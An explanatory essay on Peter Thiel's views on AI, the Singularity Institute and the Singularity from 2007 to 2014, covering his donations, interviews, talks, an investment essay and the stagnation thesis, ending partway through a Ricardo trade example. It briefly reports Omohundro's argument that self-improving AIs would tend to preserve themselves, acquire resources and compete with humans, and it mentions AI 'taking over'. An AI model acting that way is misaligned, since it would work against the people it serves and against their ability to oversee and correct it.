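# Peter Thiel's early views on AI and the Singularity, 2007–2014

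## Why Thiel funded the Singularity Institute, and what he said about it in 2007

Peter Thiel is an American investor who co-founded the payment company PayPal, made the first outside investment in Facebook and founded the hedge fund Clarium Capital. From 2006 he was also one of the main donors to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit whose founders expected machines to become smarter than people one day and wanted those machines to be safe. Between 2007 and 2014 he gave his views on the subject in an interview, an essay, several talks, a Stanford lecture and a book, *Zero to One*. He worried about where technology was heading but also wanted it to advance faster.

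### The Singularity, the institute and the Summits

The Singularity is a point at which technology, usually through smarter-than-human intelligence, changes so fast that nobody can extrapolate the future from the past. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge coined the term in 1983 by analogy with the centre of a black hole, where physicists' models break down. He thought forecasts would break down in the same way once minds cleverer than ours existed.

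People who spoke of the Singularity expected different things. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, Bailey (2007) reported how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, sorted them into schools. Vinge's followers claimed only that nobody can see past the arrival of superior minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that exponential growth in information technology would bring the Singularity before 2050 and that people would merge with their machines. Others followed the mathematician I. J. Good, who had described a feedback loop. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn improve intelligence, a machine that redesigns itself gets better at doing so and soon far exceeds the human level.

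Thiel calls this machine strong AI, meaning one with general intelligence at or above the human level. None existed in 2007. Programs could beat the world chess champion or search the web, but each did only one kind of task. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, would say only that one could call Google "a limited artificial intelligence" (Abate, 2007, *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, San Francisco Chronicle).

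The institute's central worry was that a very capable machine might not have goals that suit people. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 that self-improving AIs would act like perfectly rational economic agents, and so would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources, which could bring them into competition with humans. The institute used the term "Friendly" AI for an AI that remains good for people even as it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky had founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose first given in its tax filings was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 the wording changed to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI and building a research community around it. Under both wordings, the institute was meant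 to help create strong AI as well as make it safe. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

The Singularity Institute's public face was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded it in 2006 with Kurzweil and Thiel. Thiel and Emerson moderated the first one, at Stanford that May. The second was held on 8 and 9 September 2007 at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Several hundred people attended, and tickets were $50. Thiel was master of ceremonies, threw the opening party at his house and gave a talk on financial markets. The institute ran the Summits until 2012 and then sold them to Singularity University.

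### What he gave

Thiel's support began with a fundraising drive that ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. He promised to match donations up to a total of $100,000, and the drive reached that limit. He joined the institute's board of advisors on 13 February 2006.

The size of Thiel's next donation is less certain. In May 2007 the institute announced a $400,000 matching challenge, which Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described as "backed by" Thiel. But the institute thanked "matching fund donors", in the plural, in its announcement, which Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) reprinted in part. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, lists $125,000 from Thiel for 2007, alongside $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Thiel therefore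 probably paid for only part of the challenge. Myers (2009), in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, put his donations at "more than $100,000", though the other records document $225,000 by then.

In late 2010 Thiel tried to get other rich people to donate. At an evening for what he called "breakthrough philanthropy", his foundation offered to match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 for each of eight organisations, including the Singularity Institute. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimated the crowd at 200, which would cap the institute's share of the match at about $200,000. How much of the match the guests used is unclear.

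MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a donor list last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in total. The list does not break this down by year, and Timelines dates the end of Thiel's funding to 2015, so some of the money may have come after 2014.

These sums were large for the institute, which got most of its revenue from Thiel and a few other big donors, according to the 2011 review. They were less large for Thiel, who in 2006 pledged a $3.5 million matching grant to the Methuselah Foundation for anti-ageing research, more than twice the total that MIRI credits to his foundation.

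### The Reason interview

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, interviewed Thiel between sessions of the September 2007 Summit. The interview, published in 2008 as *Technology Is at the Center*, is the fullest record of why Thiel funded the Singularity Institute.

Thiel's definition of the Singularity followed Vinge's analogy but emphasized speed. He described changes accelerating so much that they "break the fabric" of our ordinary extrapolations. Bailey pointed out that people at the institute meant something narrower, the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence. Thiel answered that there were "a whole slew of versions". The Singularity might come through computers, biotechnology, the enhancement of human brains, or some very strange form of nanotechnology, and he found it hard to know which trend would dominate. He said any of them might also hit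 a natural limit. For example, if Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, stopped holding tomorrow, the hopes for AI might be "deferred by centuries".

That remark places him nearer to Kurzweil than to Good. For someone who expects a feedback loop, the decisive event is a program good enough to improve itself, and a clever enough idea might produce one on existing hardware. Thiel's version depended on hardware improving for a long time. His remark also made strong AI sound as if it could easily fail to arrive, and he took a similar tone in other statements that year. Emerson (2007) circulated the institute's press release for the Summit in August, in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. In the release, Thiel conceded that AI had brought "many disappointments along the way", then added that people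 who saw nothing important going on were "living in a fantasy". He told the Chronicle that the pendulum had swung too far and people now underestimated AI.

When Bailey pressed him on whether he was betting that a Singularity would happen, Thiel declined to give a probability. He said there was something "kind of unscientific" about the idea because a Singularity would be a one-time event that nobody can run an experiment on. But he thought it too strict to dismiss everything that can't be tested. Nobody in the early twentieth century could have put a number on the chance of a communist revolution, he said, "yet people would have done well to worry about that."

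Thiel's comparison shows that a person can have reason to prepare for an event without a reliable estimate of its likelihood, but it does not show that such estimates are useless. People often put odds on one-off events such as elections, and anyone who funds one cause over another acts on some rough sense of the odds, whether or not he states it. A reader in 2007 could not have told whether Thiel thought the chance was one in two or one in a hundred. It is also revealing that he chose a catastrophe as his example of a one-off event.

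Bailey then asked about the competing view of the century, that humanity would wreck the planet. Thiel thought the environmentalists were wrong, though he admitted he was no expert. His main point was that everybody can picture a changing climate and has opinions about it, so people may well exaggerate it. With "computers running the world", he said, "there's just no imagination at all." This argument about neglect supports the claim that an extra dollar or an extra hour of thought might go further on AI, but it has no bearing on how dangerous either one is.

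Thiel said he followed much the same rule in philanthropy, giving to worthwhile causes for which "there are no market-based mechanisms". Some projects would benefit all of humanity, but whoever does the work bears the costs and receives only a small share of the benefits. They may also take 20, 30 or 40 years, too long for a company to profit from, and they may be too odd for governments and universities. Thiel thought such work was probably "systematically underfunded", and called the institute a great example. Economists would call this a public good. If someone works out how to make AI friendly, people who gave nothing benefit as much as the donors, so few people have a reason to give.

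The reasoning fits AI safety well, but Thiel said in the same answer that it fits research on ageing equally well. It doesn't depend on AI being likely to go wrong. He came closest to naming danger as a motive when he said it was "not generally a bad thing" to see that technology took a good course and not a bad one.

### The reply to Bill Joy

Thiel addressed danger directly when Bailey brought up Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy's famous article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" had argued for relinquishment, the idea that people should give up developing AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology because they are too dangerous to handle. Thiel called this so mistaken that it was "not even wrong".

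Thiel accepted Joy's premise that the technologies are dangerous, but argued that relinquishment would bring about the future Joy feared. If the "virtuous people" stopped, people with fewer scruples would continue the work. A ban in the United States wouldn't prevent this, and he thought it arrogant to assume that all the smart people live there. The Chinese military or people working for terrorist groups might build the technology. Stopping everyone would require control of technology all over the world, and therefore "a totalitarian world-state". Thiel considered this about as bad an outcome as there is; he had just told Bailey that the totalitarian disasters of the twentieth century had made him a libertarian. He thought free countries would probably develop these technologies in a more benign way, but that regulation and cultural disapproval were holding them back. "We don't know where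 it's going to go," he said, but the best course for them was "to just hit the accelerator really hard."

Thiel's argument against a country abandoning AI research alone is strong, because that country would lose its influence over the result and gain little safety. But he moved straight from there to a world state, skipping the options in between. At the same Summit, James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, suggested handling AI like nuclear weapons and allowing only governments to own it. Governments have slowed the spread of those weapons for decades through treaties and inspections, though imperfectly, without a world state. Bailey objected that governments are themselves dangerous owners, and that nobody could permanently keep determined individuals from building AIs in secret. Both objections have some force. The second was especially strong in 2007,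 when AI research needed only people and ordinary computers, while a bomb needs rare materials that inspectors can count. Still, a control that only delays the worst actors has some value, and Thiel's two options exclude it. Other proposals at the Summit did not require anyone to stop AI research. The researcher J. Storrs Hall wanted AI source code to be open so that outsiders could inspect it, much as auditors inspect a company's books.

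Thiel did favor some caution. Shortly before Joy's name came up, he had said that humans face "real choices" about which technologies to foster and which "we should be more careful about". He gave no example of the second kind, and his reply to Joy did not indicate what being careful would involve. He still disliked worldwide control in August 2024, when he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that global governance of AI "sounds even worse" than the scenario its advocates wanted to prevent. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024) transcribes the conversation.

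The last step is the weakest, because even if stopping would fail, it doesn't follow that going as fast as possible is the best alternative. Thiel also needed to show at least two things, neither of which he defended. One was that free countries would keep their lead, with rivals neither copying the work nor speeding up in response. The other was that haste would not make the technology more dangerous. And if nobody knows where the technology is going, that is at least as good a reason to keep the ability to steer it as to speed up. Thiel did have a separate reason to want speed, since delay also harms people. He told Bailey he was frustrated that government interference was slowing research on longer life.

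The dangers Thiel named in 2007 all came from people: a hostile army, terrorists, or the "Orwellian state" that he told Abate might use AI. If the danger is bad owners, it helps a great deal for better owners to develop AI first. The institute feared that even well-meaning developers would fail to get a machine's goals right. An American laboratory could make that mistake as easily as a Chinese one, and more easily if it was in a hurry.

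Thiel could fund safety research and still want faster progress, because the institute was not then asking anyone to slow down. Ben Goertzel, its research director from 2007, gave a talk at that year's Summit called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". Bailey's own case for the institute resembled Thiel's reply to Joy. He argued that since nobody can stop the bad actors for good, one should hope that somebody builds a friendly AI first. A donor who believed this could want progress to be both faster and safer. The two goals conflict only if making AI friendly takes longer than making it powerful, and in the interview Thiel did not say what he would want in that case.

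Thiel later fell out with the people he had funded. In a talk to the Oxford Union, he remembered the institute as pushing "a sort of accelerationist utopian technology", and said that by 2015 he sensed that it had shifted "from transhumanism to Luddite". New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (January 2023) transcribes part of the talk. Thiel's funding ended in 2015, so 2014 is the last full year in which he spoke about AI as one of the institute's backers.

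## Betting on a good outcome: the 2007 Summit talk and the 2008 essay

Thiel declined to put odds on a Singularity in the Reason interview. At the same Summit, on 9 September 2007, he gave a talk about how to invest without knowing the odds. MIRI lists the talk as "Financial markets and the Singularity". Five months later he made much the same argument in a long essay, but he wrote about globalization instead of the Singularity and barely mentioned AI.

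### The talk

Thiel began with the range of possible futures, which can be drawn as a bell curve with ordinary futures in the middle and extreme ones at the two ends, or tails. He thought the tails were "much fatter than people think", meaning that the world is likelier than people assume to go extraordinarily well or badly. In his view, a successful Singularity would bring the biggest boom ever, while a failed one would "blow up the whole world" and leave nothing to invest in.

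Thiel joked that people who predict the end of the world "will still not make a lot of money" even if they are right, so the only bet worth making is on success. Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* quotes that line from a video of the talk, along with his prediction that one company or team would end up "worth more than everything else put together". To profit, an investor would have to own part of the winner or something whose price rises with it, such as San Francisco real estate, which Axios suggests.

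In the talk, Thiel expected the winner to "take over the whole world" and counted that as the good case. This seems at odds with the interview, in which he called a totalitarian world state about as bad an outcome as there is. He may have meant only that a company would dominate its markets. But an AI that competed with people for resources, as Omohundro feared, would also look like one entity taking over, and an investor couldn't tell from the returns whether the takeover was good for anyone else.

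Thiel then used the fat tails to explain why the previous 25 to 30 years had brought bigger booms and busts than ever. According to the textbooks, markets should become smoother as information spreads, with stocks rising by perhaps 6% a year. He thought big swings were to be expected if the future will be either wonderful or terrible and investors keep guessing what will decide it. They had bet on outer space in the late 1960s, then on Japan, then on the internet, and by 2007 on financial engineering and emerging markets. He expected more such booms over the next ten or twenty years. He thought one bet would eventually be right, but guessed that it would be "none of the above".

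Thiel asked whether March 2000, when internet shares peaked, was "a peak of clarity" rather than the height of a mania, as most people remember it. He suggested that investors might have correctly seen that the old economy was doomed within 20 or 30 years and bet on the only way out they could see.

### The same argument with globalization

The essay, "The Optimistic Thought Experiment", came out in the February/March 2008 issue of Policy Review, a journal of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Thiel asks how an investor should allow for a "secular apocalypse", which he defines as a world where capitalism fails. The term covers human extinction, "most likely through a runaway technological disaster", but also wars and crises that drive rich countries into fascism or anarchy. He groups these together because free markets stop working in all of them, so nobody can cash in an investment.

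Thiel mentions AI in the essay only as "murderous robots", in a list that also includes runaway global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology that dissolves the living world, and nuclear bombs in briefcases. He writes far more about the spread of nuclear weapons. The good outcome is now successful globalization, in which barriers to trade and travel between countries come down. The alternative is a world war, which modern weapons would make apocalyptic. Thiel therefore argues that investors "have no choice but to bet on globalization".

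Thiel retells the history of bubbles to fit his argument. In 1720 French investors bid up the Mississippi Company until its value approached that of France, although the Louisiana Territory, which was supposed to produce the profits, had only a few thousand French inhabitants. In the 1920s people speculated on cars and radio, which were expected to bring the world together. Shares in the radio company RCA rose from $11 in 1924 to $114 in September 1929, then fell below $3 by 1932.

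The connection between bubbles and globalization is not obvious. An admirer who wrote an early blog response, *Peter Thiel's Optimistic Thought Experiment*, had read the essay twice and still could not follow it. Thiel argues that investors make their largest mistakes where the possible outcomes differ most. They don't start manias over utility companies, because they know roughly what those companies will earn. It is far less certain whether the world will unite, and how. In a footnote, Thiel adds that technology is the only other domain with such a wide range of outcomes, which links the essay to the talk.

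He concludes that the recent booms in Japan, the internet, housing and China were parts of a single "Great Boom", in which investors kept attaching the same hope of a unified world to different markets. In his view, the Great Boom will turn out not to have been a bubble if globalization succeeds, but will have been the last and greatest bubble in history if it fails.

Several passages in the talk and the essay are nearly interchangeable. The line about a peak of clarity appears in both. In the talk, the investors of the 1960s expected whoever controlled outer space to drive the Singularity, while in the essay the conquest of space is the most literal form of globalization. The globalization version predates the talk. In a Big Think interview recorded on 5 September 2007, four days earlier, Thiel had explained three centuries of bubbles as bets on globalization. He seems to have fitted one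 theory of markets to two audiences. Since the theory works for any event that would either transform the world or end it, the talk is weak evidence that Thiel had thought hard about AI in particular.

### The $100 share

The essay illustrates the theory with a share that will be worth $100 if globalization succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is 1 in 10, so the share's expected value is $10, and an ordinary investor would pay no more than that. But the share is worth $100 in every world where investors survive. Thiel asks whether it would make sense to pay more than $10, "and indeed any price up to $100".

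The argument for paying more is that cash also becomes worthless if globalization fails. Suppose the share costs $60. If globalization succeeds, the buyer has $100 and someone who kept the cash has $60. If it fails, both have nothing. The buyer never does worse, so buying is the better choice at any price below $100, however small the chance of success.

The argument depends on cash becoming completely worthless after a failure. Let *v* be the value of a dollar after a failure, relative to its value after a success. An investor who pays *P* has a 0.1 chance of gaining 100 − *P* and a 0.9 chance of losing *vP*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *P* = 10 / (0.1 + 0.9*v*). If *v* is zero, the most an investor should pay is Thiel's $100, and if *v* is one, it is the ordinary $10. If a dollar keeps a tenth of its value, the limit is about $53, and if it keeps half, about $18. So even a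 modest chance that money will be useful after a disaster removes much of the increase above $10.

People often do have a use for money when globalization fails. By Thiel's own account, globalization collapsed after 1914 and again after 1929, and reached its low point in 1949. Many investors lived through those years, and those who had kept cash in 1929 were much better off than RCA's shareholders. Thiel's answer is that a modern world war would leave nothing behind. That may be true of a large nuclear war, but his definition of secular apocalypse also includes fascism and anarchy, in which people survive and some possessions remain useful. Near the end of the essay, he also predicts that support for globalization will soon fall, and he warns readers not to confuse such a backlash with the end of the world. The example doesn't account for this kind of future, in which globalization goes badly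 but investors survive.

A reader made a similar objection in the comments on *Apocalypse and Bubbles*, investor Fred Wilson's AVC post about the essay. The reader argued that investors could ignore the apocalypse early in the Cold War because either everyone would live or everyone would die. But attacks on the scale of 11 September 2001 or somewhat larger, the reader said, leave a poorer and more fearful world in which markets still operate, so prices must reflect them.

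*Disaster Resilience and Asset Prices* (2020) traces economists' work on disasters of this kind to Thomas Rietz, who showed in 1988 that a small chance of a disaster makes investors demand much higher returns from shares and accept low returns on safe assets. Fear of a survivable disaster therefore makes shares cheaper relative to safe assets, whereas Thiel expected fear of a total disaster to drive share prices up. The Covid-19 pandemic was a survivable disaster, and investors who had bet on globalization lost money in it. Share prices fell most sharply at firms with high exposure to China and to international trade, and at firms with large debts and little cash.

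The survivors' position might be different for AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models investors who fear that AI will take away their income without killing them. Shares in AI companies would pay off in that future, so investors buy them as insurance, which helps explain the shares' high prices. The effect depends on people being unable to buy into some AI companies, and it weakens as extinction becomes more likely, because investors can't use the insurance if they die. This supports Thiel's belief that fear can push up the price of a bet on technology. But the investors in this model pay extra because of a bad future they expect to survive, and Thiel's example leaves out that kind of future.

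Thiel also assumes that the share will do well if the world does, but his own historical examples show that a share can fail even when the world does well. He notes in a footnote that the Louisiana Territory was worth more than all of France in 2007, but that the French speculators of 1720 captured almost none of this wealth. Later in the essay he distinguishes China from "China", the overpriced companies that the Chinese state sells to outsiders, and technology from "technology", such as a website selling pet food. If only one in ten shares on offer belongs to a real winner and the rest become worthless, a share picked at random is worth $10 on average even when globalization succeeds.

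### Insurance and spending

Thiel's best real example is reinsurance, the business of insuring insurance companies against very large losses. He noticed that Warren Buffett had moved his company, Berkshire Hathaway, into insurance and reinsurance, and he called this perhaps one of the purest bets on the optimistic thought experiment. An insurer collects premiums now and pays only if disaster strikes, and a big enough disaster would leave nobody to make a claim.

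In a footnote, Thiel distinguishes four outcomes for the insurer, more than he does for the $100 share. With no major catastrophe, the insurer keeps the whole premium. After one like the attacks of 11 September 2001, it pays out, then raises its prices by more than it lost. After a larger one, such as a surprise nuclear bomb, it has significant losses, though the government may bail it out or cancel the policies. It would lose everything only in the fourth case, when no market or government remains. The footnote makes the reinsurance example more convincing than the share because it explains how an insurer might survive the middle cases. But in the third case the insurer needs taxpayers to rescue it or customers to go unpaid, so the bet is safe partly because other people bear the loss.

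Premiums are therefore also a poor guide to the largest dangers. An insurer that charges far too little for the risk of human extinction will never have to pay a claim for it. Insurance could cost the same whether AI had a substantial chance of killing everyone or no chance at all.

A different objection is that people can spend their money before the world ends. In Thiel's example, the alternative to buying the share is holding cash, but someone who spends the cash this year enjoys it whether or not the world survives. If a dollar spent now is worth as much to that person as a dollar in the good future, the share is again worth only $10.

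Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this idea to test AI forecasts. If people expected advanced AI to destroy everyone soon, they would save less and spend more, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract the remaining savings. If they expected AI to make them rich, they would want to borrow against their future wealth, which would also raise rates. Inflation-adjusted interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years are low, so Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is a long way off or markets are badly wrong about it. On their view, prices can reflect a coming catastrophe even though nobody can collect on a bet that it will happen.

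Savers might not behave this way. Someone who expects a 90% chance of disaster might keep saving for the other 10%, which is close to what Thiel recommends. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objects that "economic growth" is not a single thing, so a simple link from faster growth to higher rates may not hold. Thiel's argument works better for a fund manager than for a household. The manager has to invest clients' money somewhere and can ignore scenarios in which every investment fails, while a household can spend its money instead of investing it.

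The effect on price also depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of success were 98%, the share would be worth $98 in expectation and $100 in the worlds where investors survive. A 2% chance that civilization ends would justify an enormous effort to prevent it, but the difference in price would be too small to notice. Thiel suggests that extreme valuations "may be an indirect measure of the narrowness of the path set before us". That would require investors to think disaster very likely, and he gives no evidence that buyers of internet shares in 1999 did. Commenters on Wilson's post offered simpler explanations. One blamed cheap credit for most bubbles. Another pointed out that fund managers earn a great deal when they win and only slightly less when they lose, so they would bet heavily however likely they thought an apocalypse was.

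### The investor and the donor

Thiel treats catastrophe as a serious possibility but argues that investors should set it aside. In 2007 he was also a donor to an organisation that wanted to make catastrophe less likely. The two positions are compatible because an investor takes the odds as given, while a donor tries to change them. Suppose donations raise the chance of success in his example from 10% to 11%. The expected value of the share rises from $10 to $11, but it is still worth $100 in the worlds where investors survive. Someone already willing to pay $100 would therefore pay no more after the improvement. Markets would not reward making the world safer, which supports what Thiel told Reason about giving to causes that markets neglect.

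He expressed the donor's view at the Summit too. *Liveblogging the Singularity Summit 2007* (2007) reports that he opened the first morning by predicting a century far greater or far more terrible than the last, a line that reappears almost unchanged in the essay. He then said the audience was there to "make sure that it is going to be greater, and not more terrible". The institute thought this was possible, and in its press release Emerson described a period of "temporary but powerful leverage to influence the outcome".

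The two roles conflict when investment changes the odds. If whoever builds strong AI fastest is also likely to build it carelessly, funding the fastest team makes the surviving worlds richer but survival less likely. A major early investor can't ignore this effect the way a small shareholder can. Thiel does not discuss it, although he ends the Hoover Institution essay by saying that the contest will be close and that individual choices will be "of decisive significance". If he is right, the 1 in 10 chance depends partly on what investors do.

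*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that people who acknowledge a risk of extinction have less incentive to prevent it. People give less weight to years they may not live to see, and a risk of extinction gives them another reason to do so. Much of the benefit of preventing extinction comes in those later years, so they give that benefit less weight too. A donor who cares equally about people in every period can resist this reasoning, but an investor who thinks only about personal returns has little reason to.

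The essay comes closest to joining the two roles when Thiel proposes "New Defense", a new industry in which investors would make money by reducing the danger. It would protect people against the spread of destructive technologies, unlike the existing defence industry, which he accuses of inventing new ways to kill large numbers of people. He argues that if humanity survives the century, it will probably have needed such protection, so the companies that supplied it should be valuable. He takes the absence of such an industry as a sign of the "complacent myopia" of Silicon Valley's venture capitalists.

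AI safety would fit the description, though Thiel does not mention it. Such protection is largely a public good, like the causes he funded as a donor. Some kinds can be sold to a government or a firm, but no customer pays for survival itself. New Defense might therefore be essential and still be a poor investment.

At the end of the essay, Thiel complains that one could be more optimistic "if others were not so naively 'optimistic'", and says the danger frightens him less than the refusal of "the best and brightest" to try to make sense of it. He meant the thought experiment to get investors to think about catastrophe so they could work out what avoiding it would require, not to reassure them. But it does not explain how AI might come to harm people or what would prevent that, and an investor could follow the advice without asking either question.

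Both versions also leave out the possibility that neither outcome arrives for a long time. In the talk, the Singularity either succeeds or destroys the world, and an investor's main problem is finding the winner. The New Atlantis reported that by the 2009 Summit, Thiel thought the most dangerous scenario was perhaps a Singularity that took too long to happen.

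## Too slow or out of control: the 2009 and 2011 Summit talks and the 2012 Stanford lecture

In October 2009, a year after the financial system nearly collapsed, Thiel gave a talk called "Macroeconomics and Singularity" at the fourth Singularity Summit, in which he explained why a late Singularity worried him. The Summit had moved to the 92nd Street Y in New York. More than 800 people attended, and a weekend ticket cost $498, according to Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009).

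### The fear of delay

Thiel began by listing things that might go wrong and asking the audience to raise their hands for the ones that worried them. A blogger for The New Atlantis in the hall estimated that 10% raised their hands for robots killing humans, 15% for a totalitarian state with new tools of oppression, 20% for a Middle Eastern war made worse by technology, and 30% for runaway biotechnology. About 30% also raised their hands for a Singularity that takes too long to happen, to much laughter and applause. Thiel said that people rarely talk about this last scenario but that it was perhaps the most dangerous.

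Later retellings dropped the "perhaps". Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, wrote that a late Singularity was Thiel's "biggest fear for the future". The live account is more tentative and probably more reliable.

Thiel's reason had to do with debt. A loan is a claim on the borrower's future income, and people lend and borrow expecting some rate of growth. Suppose everyone expects incomes to rise by 3% a year for 30 years. Incomes would end up about 2.4 times as high, and people could take on debts to match. If incomes rise by only 1% a year, they end up about 1.35 times as high, little more than half of what people expected, and many of the debts go bad. Thiel thought something like this had just happened, and he told the audience to think of the crisis as a technology crisis, not a housing or credit crisis. In an interview that Kling (2011) quoted, he blamed credit crises on technological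 progress that is "not as good as people expected." He believed global stability depended on a "Good Singularity" because society had already borrowed against decades of growth.

Thiel's main evidence for a slowdown was that American real wages had not risen since 1973, even though Americans worked many more hours than before. People in the 1960s had instead expected everyone to be rich and bored. Khan (2009), in *Singularity Summit 2009*, reported that Thiel also asked the audience to look at 1950s science fiction and notice how little the world had changed since. Khan called it "a pessimistic view" overall.

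In a comment, a reader of The New Atlantis disputed both wage claims. The reader wrote that wages leave out health insurance and other benefits, that total pay including these had risen dramatically, and that average hours had fallen from 1,888 a year in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008. The point about benefits weakens Thiel's case, although the reader's figure for recent growth, 17% in four years, seems not to be adjusted for inflation. Thiel may have been thinking of households, which did more paid work in total as more women took jobs, but his claim about hours was wrong for the average worker. Median wages are also an imperfect measure of technological progress, since they can stay flat when most of the gains go to people at the top.

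Even with better data, the argument supports growth in general more than it supports strong AI. Cheaper energy or better medicine could also provide the 3% a year that lenders count on, so a late Singularity is dangerous on these grounds only if nothing else can keep growth going.

After the talk, the blogger asked Thiel what would happen once growth reached its limits. Thiel replied that there might be another collapse like that of the previous two years. Asked again whether growth had no limits, he said people would have to deal with more bumps in the road when they came. The blogger later wondered why it was so important to speed up innovation if a collapse would come anyway. One reader answered that a more advanced society could deflect a meteor or stop a pandemic. That is a good reason to want progress, but it has nothing to do with debt. By Thiel's own argument, borrowing against ever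 more growth could make the eventual collapse bigger.

Thiel also dismissed the worry that enhancing some people would divide humanity into superhumans and everyone else. When a questioner brought up this warning by the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, Thiel called Fukuyama hysterical and said that technology filters down to everyone, as mobile phones had.

He also joined Yudkowsky and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey on a panel. According to The New Atlantis (2009), Thiel said that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". He added that computers overtaking people at chess when he was young had been good for him, because it made him realise he shouldn't put himself under so much stress to excel at the game. Khan thought he seemed "a little out of place" on the panel.

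### The stagnation thesis

Thiel called his talk at the 2011 Summit "Back to the Future". That year he also published "The End of the Future", an essay in National Review. By then people called his complaint about slow progress the stagnation thesis. Parloff (2014), in *Peter Thiel disagrees with you*, summarised it as the claim that advances in computing and communications have hidden disappointing progress in energy, transport, medicine and space travel. Thiel contrasted enormous progress in "the world of bits" with much less in "the world of atoms".

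This was an odd message for a conference about accelerating technology. At the 2009 Summit, Kurzweil had spoken about the exponential growth of information technology. Thiel could agree with him about computers and still believe that most of the economy had slowed down.

Thiel mostly blamed regulation. When the historian Niall Ferguson asked him why innovation had been so concentrated in technology and finance, he answered, "Everything else is being regulated to death." Ferguson predicted in *The Pessimistic Billionaire* (Newsweek, February 2012) that Thiel and his friends would keep innovating in the few sectors that governments had left alone.

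The economist Kenneth Rogoff, who debated the thesis with Thiel at Oxford, replied that most scientists he knew believed they were changing the world as fast as ever. This is weak evidence, because researchers tend to be excited about their own work in slow decades too. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) makes a better objection, that small improvements accumulate and combine until they transform a society, and that the internet and AI are already reshaping economies and governments. Thiel had exempted computing from the slowdown, so progress in AI does not refute what he said about the decades before 2011, though it does suggest that progress in computing can eventually change the rest of the economy.

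The stagnation thesis also gives a reason, missing in 2009, why delay would be worse than killer robots. A debt crisis is painful, but people recover from it, so it seems an inadequate reason on its own. Thiel told Parloff that without growth, politics would become unstable, that instability would lead to global conflict, and that conflict might end in the secular apocalypse of his 2008 essay. On this view, stagnation itself threatens human survival. Each step is possible, but Thiel did not say how likely he thought any of them was, and by then Japan's economy had grown slowly for two decades without political collapse or war.

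Thiel gave a talk at Harvard in March 2015 with the same main title as his 2011 talk. According to the abstract, *Back to the Future* (Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, 2015), people were discussing either short-term worries about smartphones or "very long term nightmares" such as AI replacing humanity, and neglecting the next twenty years.

### Deep Thought

Thiel taught a course on startups at Stanford in spring 2012 and gave one class, "Deep Thought", to AI. Blake Masters, a law student, published an essay on each class, collected in *Notes Essays—Peter Thiel’s CS183* (2012). Masters warned that the account of this class was "not a transcript", so the exact wording may not be Thiel's.

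In the first class of the course, Thiel had described four theories about the future of technology: progress levels off, it moves in cycles, it leads to a Singularity, or some advance destroys us. He thought people gave too much credence to the first two and so probably underestimated the other two.

"Deep Thought" began with how strange an AI could be. Thiel suggested that computers are more diverse than humans, the reverse of what people usually think. All human minds fall within a tiny part of the range that evolution could produce anywhere in the universe. The range of possible AIs is wider still, because engineers can build things that evolution can't. Evolution works by small steps and could never produce a supersonic bird with titanium wings.

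He made a similar point about how intelligent an AI could be. On a scale that runs from a mouse through an unintelligent person to Einstein, people tend to place a future AI slightly above Einstein. Thiel saw no reason why the scale should stop there, and suggested that a mouse might understand relativity more easily than we could understand how such a machine thinks.

Masters's notes prompted a thread on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had started, titled *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class @ Stanford*. One commenter pointed out that the AIs people can build might be much less varied than the AIs that could exist, and perhaps less varied than human minds. Another replied that the first AIs would build others, which would build more. That assumes early AIs will be good at AI research, which the first commenter doubted.

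Thiel also asked whether an AI would be all-powerful and whether it would love us. He said these questions seemed incomprehensible but might be worth asking. The second resembles the institute's question of whether a machine's goals would suit people, but Thiel raised it as a parallel with theology and did not ask how engineers might influence the answer.

### Would a superhuman AI trade with us?

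Thiel offered two ways of thinking about machines that take over people's work. One came from the Luddites, textile workers who smashed machines to save their livelihoods. On their view, people should destroy the machines before the machines destroy them. The other came from the economist David Ricardo, who showed why two countries gain from trade when each specialises. On his view, people who lose work to a machine can move to something they do relatively better, and everyone ends up with more.

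Ricardo's argument works even if one side is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a person can make 1 unit of good A or 0.5 units of good B, and an AI can make 3,000 units of either. To make one A, the person gives up 0.5 B and the AI gives up 1 B. Because the person gives up less, economists say the person has a comparative advantage in A, even though the AI makes it 3,000 times faster.

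Now suppose the two trade 1 A for 0.75 B. The person spends an hour making 1 A and trades it for 0.75 B, instead of the 0.5 B they could have made in that hour. The AI gives up 0.75 B for the A, instead of the 1 B it would have given up to make the A itself. Both gain 0.25 B, which would take the person half an hour to make and the AI 0.3 seconds.

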